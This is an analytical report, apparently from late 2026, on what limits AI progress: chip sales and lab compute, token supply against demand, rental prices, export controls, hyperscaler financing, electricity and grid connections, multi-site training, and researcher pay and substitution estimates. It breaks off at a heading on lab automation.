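Quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

Epoch AI estimates that installed AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and that by the end of the year companies had bought capacity equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, 4 million of them in the last quarter. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would buy the equivalent of another 29 million H100s in 2026, bringing the total to 49 million. Installed capacity would then grow about 2.5-fold, more slowly than in 2025, because the 2023 surge would no longer lift the average.

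Not all of those chips are running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips start operating three months after sale, or about 12 million if they take six months.

Buyers are also turning to chips from designers other than Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. This reduces buyers' dependence on Nvidia, but TPUs need the same memory, packaging and advanced wafers as Nvidia's chips.

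### What the laboratories use and spend

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
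| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. The range for DeepMind is wide because Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but also rents some of it to cloud customers and uses some to choose which adverts and videos to show.

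OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic's reported spending doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 40% of the 16 million that were probably running. A leading laboratory can therefore grow faster than the chip industry by taking compute from other users. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply.

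### The supply of tokens and the demand for them

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce for users. They assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip, Nvidia's newest at the end of 2025, was running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

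A chip first processes the user's whole request, which takes mostly arithmetic. Then it writes the answer token by token, which takes mostly memory reads. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips with B users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, the times for a complete batch are roughly

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

The rack can do arithmetic for one batch while it reads memory for another, so the slower of the two operations determines how long a batch takes. With 100 users, a batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, the arithmetic and the memory reads each take 1.3 seconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens per second, which adding more users does not increase.

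Emberson and Sevilla then allowed for a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. They also adjusted the estimate to match 111 real tests, which reduced it to about 400,000 tokens per second per rack. Longer requests greatly lower this rate because the model must process more earlier text for each token it writes.

They expect supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as computing capacity. Their evidence on demand is less direct. The number of tokens that Google processes grew about tenfold in a year, as did the estimated total for all providers. They also estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI. At those rates, engineers alone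 would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

The table applies the two growth rates to these estimates, with supply and demand both starting at the end of 2025.

| Length of request | Supply, output tokens per second | Time until demand exceeds supply, from 200 million | From 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
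| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already exceeded |

When the supply runs out therefore depends mainly on how people use the models. It could run out by late 2026 if they use coding agents that read long files, but there would be spare capacity for years if they ask short questions.

Emberson and Sevilla call their estimates highly uncertain. They don't know how large the models behind today's demand are, and small models may account for much of the growth. Prices fell during the period, which encouraged use. The calculation also leaves out efficiency improvements, and closed models may work differently from Kimi K2.6. Counting only 40% of the world's computing power understates supply, but assuming that all of it serves users overstates supply, since laboratories also need chips for research.

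Capacity to serve long requests may be growing faster than assumed. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, based on an index that also counts memory and connections between chips. If demand grows tenfold, the shortage will still get worse, but more slowly.

### Prices and rationing

Rental prices are a more direct test of scarcity. Old chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported that in early 2026 on-demand prices were rising even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. By May, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI.

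Anthropic also rationed its service by cutting users' quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to work at other times. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with about $2 based on OpenAI's spending in 2025. The true difference is smaller because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Anthropic probably paid well above the usual price to get compute quickly.

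The October fall in AI-related shares is weak evidence against a chip shortage. Investors worried that such large investments might not pay off, and they could be right about that even if every chip is in use today.

### How serving users takes compute from research

Suppose a lab divides its compute evenly between customers and research, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and quadruples the total in a year. If customers then need seven times as much compute as before, serving them takes seven-eighths of the new total and leaves research with the same amount it had. If they need ten times as much, demand exceeds the lab's entire supply, and it has to raise prices, limit use or offer smaller models.

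Reinforcement learning makes the competition for compute more direct, because generating attempts at a task uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer. Researchers' own use of AI adds to demand. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

However, customers also pay for research, so a laboratory that turned them away to run more experiments would have less money for chips the next year. Anthropic still seems to have protected its research. In the first half of 2026, it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, about two-thirds of its reported compute bill. At least part of the shortage therefore fell on customers.

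### Whether efficiency gains ease the shortage

The most optimistic case rests on falling costs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. With spending on compute up 70% in a year, even a ninefold fall in cost would allow developers to serve about 15 times as many tokens of the same quality, more than the tenfold growth in demand.

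Some of the gain comes from better chips. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Developers have also improved performance by reducing the precision of the numbers in their calculations from 32 bits to 8 or 4, but there is little room to go further. Most of the fall in cost has to come from smaller models and better software.

Efficiency gains can relieve the compute shortage for users who are content with last year's quality, but they help less when users move to the newest model and give it longer tasks. Epoch AI also notes that cheaper tokens create new uses, so efficiency gains cause some of the growth in demand. In a shortage, everyday users would probably move to small, cheap models, and companies would keep the large ones for work such as programming. Laboratories could also free chips for research by serving customers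 with smaller models.

### Export controls and Chinese developers

Chinese developers are also short of chips because US law restricts which ones they can buy. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year.

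Smuggling fills part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. China's total would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI was using.

China can't easily make up the difference itself, because the controls also cover HBM, logic dies and the equipment to make them. Huawei produced about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, using a separate supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

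Memory may be the hardest part to replace. In December 2024, just before new controls restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. Chinese companies could draw on that stock for a time. The controls freed up memory for US chip designers, who took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025.

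### Finance

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Their capital spending was $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Estimates for 2026 range from just over $690 billion (FactSet, 2026) to $777 billion (Vanguard).

Epoch AI found that the companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their cash from operations about 23%, so spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. On these trends, Oracle had already crossed that point by June and Amazon was crossing it. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's cash after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

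The companies are spending more cash than they bring in, but they can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion from shareholders, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five companies are still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. Lenders could stop financing smaller cloud companies that depend on debt well before Microsoft or Alphabet had trouble raising money.

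In late 2026, chips still limited the largest buyers more than money did. If money had been the tighter limit, these companies would not have offered to build factories for their suppliers, and TSMC would have found it hard to raise prices.

That could change in 2027 or 2028. Vanguard cites a consensus forecast that capital spending will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay at $1.1–1.2 trillion until 2030. Annual growth of 70% in spending and 49% in performance per dollar together increase new computing capacity about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the recent growth in chip sales. If spending stopped growing, new capacity would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, even if TSMC could make more chips. But such forecasts have been too low before. Wall Street's estimate for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

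Whether lenders and shareholders keep paying will depend largely on what AI developers earn. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, and estimates that quadrupling the leading laboratories' compute each year would eventually require total capital spending to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion, spending could grow that fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

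## Electricity

Chips can't provide compute without electricity, and the largest data centres now need as much as a city. San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average, or 0.8 gigawatts (GW).

### From chips to gigawatts

Suppose a developer installs 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One chip draws up to 700 watts, but the processors, fans and network equipment around it bring the total to roughly 1,250 watts per chip. The computing hardware then needs

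200,000 × 1,250 watts = 250 MW.

This figure is the site's IT power, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. To include them, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so the whole site needs 300 to 350 MW. Published estimates for Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips of this generation in early 2025, match that range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 300 MW, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 350 MW.

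By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s, which would need 30 GW at 1,500 watts each. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same figure for the world's AI data centres in late 2025, which is about the peak demand of New York State. Both figures are probably based on the same chip sales, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

Computation per watt improves by about 40% a year. If installed computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, power demand grows about 1.8-fold and passes 100 GW in early 2028.

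### The largest sites

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from November 2026.

| Data centre | IT power in November 2026 | Planned IT power | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | below 1,531 MW | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | below 824 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
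| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | below 824 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | below 824 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first three is uncertain. It also changes quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity passed from a Google site to Colossus 1 and then to New Carlisle between August 2024 and June 2025. In November 2026, Colossus 2 led in computing capacity even though New Carlisle had more power, presumably because Colossus 2's chips do more computation per watt.

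Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, half from using more chips and half from using better ones, and their power needs doubled each year. On these trends, the leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. The researchers thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, and expected power to be the main constraint.

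So far the largest sites have kept up with a yearly doubling of power. Colossus 1 had 300 MW in March 2025, and doubling that every year gives about 950 MW in November 2026, slightly less than New Carlisle's 1,037 MW. Under known plans, the largest site will have 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028, which means doubling about every 16 months, compared with every 10 months since mid-2024. But Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and companies have built the largest ones in under two years, so a bigger site could still open in 2028.

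### Power for a single training run

A data centre usually runs many jobs at once, so its capacity isn't the same as the power one training run draws. The largest runs drew just over 100 MW in 2025. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, forecast in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. More efficient chips reduce the power this takes, and so do longer runs, which spread the same work over more days. Many runs already last over 100 days, so the forecasters expect durations to grow by only 10–20% a year, down from 26–50%. With compute growing 4.5-fold, efficiency 40% and duration 15%, annual growth in power is

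4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8.

Their range is 2.2 to 2.9. They forecast demand but did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. The forecast depends on how fast compute grows. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, the same formula would give growth of 1.55-fold, and the largest training run in 2030 would need about 1 GW.

### Electricity use by all data centres

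*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data centres' electricity consumption, for AI and all other uses, at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 GW. It projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would raise data centres' share of world electricity demand from 1.5% to about 3%.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity consumption rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. Enlit, citing the same research, reports a 50% rise for AI-focused data centres. The IEA expects these centres to triple their consumption by 2030, which is only about 25% a year, so its projection already assumes that growth will slow markedly. The IEA also mentions near-term bottlenecks.

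Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in the United States. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that this share will reach 9% to 17% by 2030, up from 4–5%. That range is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

### Generation, connection and equipment

A country can have enough power stations while a data center developer waits years for a grid connection, and a developer with a connection agreement can still lack a transformer. News about an "AI power shortage" often mixes up these limits on generation, grid connections and equipment.

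Total generation is the least restrictive of these constraints in the United States. Companies planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, according to government figures cited by Live in the Future (2026). Most of that is solar and batteries, according to the site, while data centres run all night. This somewhat limits how much the new capacity helps, but the existing system also has a lot of spare capacity, because utilities build for the few hours of highest demand and many plants are idle most of the year. For example, the Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland produces 2% of what it could and has about 800 MW to spare.

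Connecting one large site to the grid is harder. The grid operator has to check that local lines can carry the load and may need to build new ones. Requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI, which is more than twice as long as building the data centre. John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would take some work.

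Texas has the most dramatic queue. Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, had requests for 63 GW in December 2024 and 226 GW a year later. The later figures come from Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

| ERCOT, 2026 | Projects | Gigawatts |
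|---|---|---|
| Record peak demand (July) | – | 91 |
| All requests, about 90% from data centres (August) | over 1,800 | 474 |
| Conditionally in the top tier (September) | 204 | 66.4 |
| In the second tier, for further study | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from the first group study | 373 | 302.2 |

The September groups add up to 497 GW, so they can't cover exactly the same requests as the August total. Most of the queue will never be built. A developer can apply at several places for a single data centre, and the chair of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the load would not come. But even the top tier is more than twice the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025.

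Equipment is the third limit. *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that waiting times for large transformers have gone from months to years and that gas turbines are scarcer still. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* forecasts that shortages of transformers, turbines and transmission lines will last for several years. Faster permitting does not relieve these shortages, and developers that generate their own power instead of using the grid need turbines even more.

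### Is power already the bottleneck?

People who see electricity as the bottleneck argue mainly that it takes too long to get. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats "speed-to-power", how fast a site can get electricity for its chips, as the central principle. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues wrote in *US Grid Constraints* (June 2026) that the grid couldn't add capacity fast enough for the largest buyers.

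Governments have also caused delays. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection in Texas. ERCOT paused its first group study and stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits. Permitting resumed in mid-November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. Loudoun County in Virginia also voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD.

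The Texas pause is good evidence that waiting for a grid connection can delay a finished data center, but weak evidence of a shortage of power stations, since the audit also covers water, tax breaks and ownership. The state had reason to seek this information. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 companies had replied to an earlier survey on water and power. Projects that generate their own electricity and stay off the grid are exempt.

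The opposing argument is that electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. Epoch AI estimates that 10 GW of data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and $150 billion to fill with servers. Spread over five years, that is $48 billion a year. Running them constantly would use 87.6 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $7 billion at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, or about an eighth of the combined annual cost. Paying twice that price for a year would add $7 billion, less than the cost of leaving the data centres idle for two months. So a developer should accept very expensive electricity to get power sooner.

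Many AI data centres already generate their own power. Hundreds of megawatts of off-grid generation supplied the first stages of Colossus 1 and of a Meta site. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, because a plant that size needs something like a large gas pipeline. Eight months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues asked whether on-site generation could exceed 40 GW by 2028. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, the United States is technically capable of producing the gas and building the plants, and the main obstacles are institutions and regulation. Turbine supply remains a constraint, because on-site projects and utilities must order from the same manufacturers.

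Flexible use needs less new equipment. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the existing US system could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut back for 0.25% of the year, about 22 hours. Each cut would last 1.7 hours on average. A two-hour battery for a 1 GW site would cost $400 million at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, under 2% of the $24 billion for the site and its servers. If a cut outlasted the battery, the developer would have to pause some work, but losing 22 hours a year hardly matters for a training run.

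The 76 GW is a national total, though, and spare generation doesn't help where the local line is full. Grid operators also have to reward flexibility. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that no framework exists for paying large users to cut demand, and that planners assume every site draws its maximum power at the same time.

Rising rents for installed chips don't show whether chips or power is the tighter limit, because a rented chip comes with its power supply. Prices further up the supply chain are more informative. If power were the tighter limit, chips would pile up in warehouses and their makers would struggle to charge more, yet in late 2026 TSMC was planning price rises. Abilene also grew from about 240 MW in October 2025 to 824 MW thirteen months later. For the largest developers, electricity seems to delay particular sites and raise their costs, but not yet to cap total compute.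 It may well limit smaller companies that can't pay for their own turbines.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 10 GW of power at one site could spread its data centres across 23 sites. Epoch AI worked through such a case, with data centres near gas plants that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of optical fibre.

Each site holds a copy of the model, processes its share of a large batch of text, and calculates how the parameters should change. The sites then exchange results and apply the combined change, so all copies stay identical. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a run on 2,000 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 million updates, and finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take no more than a quarter of a second, so that it would lengthen training by at most 5%.

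The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters, or 1,152 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A link carrying 6,000 trillion bits per second would send them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal's trip around the ring would add 0.024 seconds, making about 0.22 seconds in all. Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

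The example run uses 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about the scale at which Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up human text. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly seven times their estimate of the effective stock of human text, so Epoch AI was testing the network rather than the supply of text. In practice, much of the compute would go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to divide among sites because they require less communication.

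Developers have already split training between sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring data centres, and Nvidia tested training between two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because a network adds points of failure and each site needs its own permits. Training over the public internet is a separate, harder problem, and Epoch AI doubts that such projects will gather as much compute as the leading developers this decade.

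Spreading a training run across several sites reduces the power needed at each one, but the total demand for generation and equipment stays the same. It may not shorten the wait for a grid connection much either, because all 23 sites in the example exceed 200 MW, the size at which requests take over 55 months. The plan therefore works best if the data centres can offer to use less power at peak times in return for an earlier connection.

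### The United States and China

China connected 429 GW of new capacity to its grid in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst cited by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar, which on average produce well below their full capacity, made up 83% of it, but coal and gas alone added 54 GW. China can also move power further. Some of its high-voltage lines carry more than 10 GW, while the strongest US lines carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

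Chinese developers have too few chips to use much of this power. The country's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents would need 3 GW at 1,500 watts each. Even if less efficient domestic chips tripled that need, it would equal 2% of the capacity China added in 2024. In data that Pilz and colleagues collected up to March 2025, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. Plentiful electricity lets Chinese developers run older or less efficient chips in larger numbers, if they can get them.

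## Researchers and engineers

Chips and electricity produce a better model only if someone chooses well what to run on them. Developers compete hard for the few people with a record of choosing well, and Meta reportedly offered some of them up to $100 million in 2025. AI agents have since taken over much of the coding in research, which changes the work laboratories need people to do.

### What people add to compute

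Suppose a researcher thinks a new way of routing tokens between experts would lower a model's loss. A full-size test could occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so she designs a version small enough to run in a day. Engineers write the code and keep the run going when chips fail. She then has to judge whether the gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether it came only from tuning the new method more carefully than the old one. Uneven tuning can mislead a whole field. Most of the reported advantage of diffusion language models disappeared once Xu and colleagues regularised the ordinary models properly.

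Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides this work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Ted Moskovitz leads an Anthropic team that works on turning compute into smarter models. Air Street Press's *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's method as reducing uncertainty before the laboratory uses the compute.

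Few people have made such decisions for the largest training runs, because few companies can afford runs that large. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimates that about a dozen companies in China can sustain heavy spending on pretraining. A shortage of chips therefore also limits how many people can learn to direct frontier research.

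The wider shortage of "AI talent" is a different problem. NSPC Batten (2026), a US policy centre, uses the term for everyone from marketing managers who make images with AI to deep learning specialists. It reports that there are too few graduates with AI degrees to meet demand and that 71% of data centre managers struggled to fill jobs in 2023. Such shortages can delay products and buildings, but hiring more graduates wouldn't quickly produce people who can plan a frontier training run.

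### The CSET survey

The best-known evidence that talent matters more than compute is a 2022 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Musser and colleagues published it in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. The team collected email addresses for about 31,000 US researchers, most of whom had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

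| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

The budget question is closer to the marginal test for a bottleneck, because respondents say what they would buy next. An input can be essential to a project even when the researcher already has plenty of it. Respondents also said they abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

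These results are weak evidence about today's leading laboratories. The main survey went out in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and most respondents worked on a far smaller scale than these laboratories do. CSET found that the heaviest users of compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often chose it as their first spending priority. Musser (2023) contrasted the AI field as a whole with "a few important but anomalous language models", which are the kind that frontier developers build.

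### Pay and recruitment since 2025

When Meta was building its superintelligence laboratory in July 2025, reports put its top signing bonuses at $100 million. According to Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, OpenAI's Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the sums were real, and cheap compared with the value such people create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus, saying the figure combined several kinds of pay.

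Offers to other engineers are much smaller. The start-up Serval, which wanted to fill 100 engineering jobs in autumn 2026, offered signing bonuses of $30,000, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). That is about 1/3,000 of the highest figure reported for Meta.

High pay did not give Meta a larger research staff. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a count by People in AI that Huxiu cites. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% over a year, and the median researcher there had been in the job for 0.8 years. Growth that fast would make the median tenure short even if few people left, because at least 60% of a staff that grows 2.5-fold in a year must have joined during that year.

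A laboratory can relieve its own shortage by hiring from competitors, but this does not increase the number of experienced researchers in the field. According to ChinaTechNews, ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's main models, lost nearly 70 specialists in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent.

### Staff costs and compute costs

As far as published accounts show, AI laboratories spend more on research compute than on research staff. At most $8.6 billion of OpenAI's R&D costs in 2025 could have gone to staff pay. The company paid Microsoft more than that, presumably mostly for compute.

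OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute in 2026 is $19 billion. At an average cost of $1 million a person, it would have to employ 19,000 research staff to spend as much on pay, and it almost certainly has fewer.

Staff are also becoming heavy users of compute through AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. The company's own cost is probably much lower, but spending on labour is becoming harder to separate from spending on compute.

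### Why high pay is hard to interpret

A laboratory may pay a researcher a very high salary because good researchers are scarce, or because it has so much compute that a small improvement in how it uses that compute is worth a great deal of money.

Suppose a researcher's ideas make a laboratory's research compute 1% more productive than the next-best candidate's would. That difference is worth $5 million a year if the laboratory uses $500 million of compute a year, and $190 million if it uses $19 billion. The most the laboratory should be willing to pay rises 38-fold, even though the researcher and the number of people with similar skills have not changed.

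Competition pushes pay towards that limit. Huxiu argues that companies also base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and that the extra pay comes with whichever position is currently the bottleneck. On this view, a star researcher's pay could fall with no decline in skill if the bottleneck moved or cloud companies had to cut spending.

Pay in China is some evidence for this explanation. The highest annual packages there reach 20 million yuan ($2.8 million), according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese laboratories have much less compute, so each improvement in how they use it is worth less to them. The comparison is rough, because the $100 million figure may cover several years and Chinese salaries are generally lower.

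High pay could still be evidence of a bottleneck if spending more on researchers sped up progress more than spending the same amount on chips. A $100 million package equals about 0.5% of OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2026. A laboratory that pays it is betting that one person will contribute more than a 0.5% increase in compute would. That may be true of a few researchers but not of the next thousand hires, so record offers don't establish a general shortage.

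### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so the labs' response should show the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers.

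The baseline version counts compute in operations. If the price of an operation falls tenfold relative to wages and a laboratory's research compute per employee rises 380-fold, σ is 2.58, because 380 is 10^2.58. Such a strong response to the lower price makes compute and labour look like good substitutes.

The other version measures compute by the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest model. Suppose that model now takes 1,000 times as many operations to train. Operations are ten times cheaper, so each experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages. With 380 times as much compute, the laboratory can run 0.38 times as many experiments per employee. The price of an experiment has risen 100-fold while the number per employee has fallen by only 62%, which gives a σ of about 0.2. By this measure, the same laboratory seems to need experiments and people in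 nearly fixed proportions.

The real estimates were just as far apart. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, and complements, which are needed together, if it is below 1.

| Data and method | σ, counting operations | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four laboratories | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
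| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but one check gives an estimate of 0.89, which is below 1 and would make labour and compute complements even in the baseline version.

The largest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on it, so they assumed that it equalled a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, a laboratory can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. Experiments per employee can then fall only if the laboratory hires more people, so the second estimate partly reflects headcount growth.

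Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI in the same year suggests a very different ratio, although the two figures may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if it were constant, but both estimates could be wrong if laboratories expanded their experiments faster than their final runs.

The frontier version has one statistical reason in its favor. If raw operations were the right measure, adding the size of the largest model to the calculation shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed completely. However, the baseline is based on better data.

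The practical disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a laboratory can predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth of its size, it can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. A fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect the estimate of σ. But if researchers or AI agents get better at extrapolating, which is what Moskovitz's team works on, they can get more research out of the same chips.

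### What the laboratories report about automation

OpenAI and Anthropic both published measures of AI's share of their research in September 2026.

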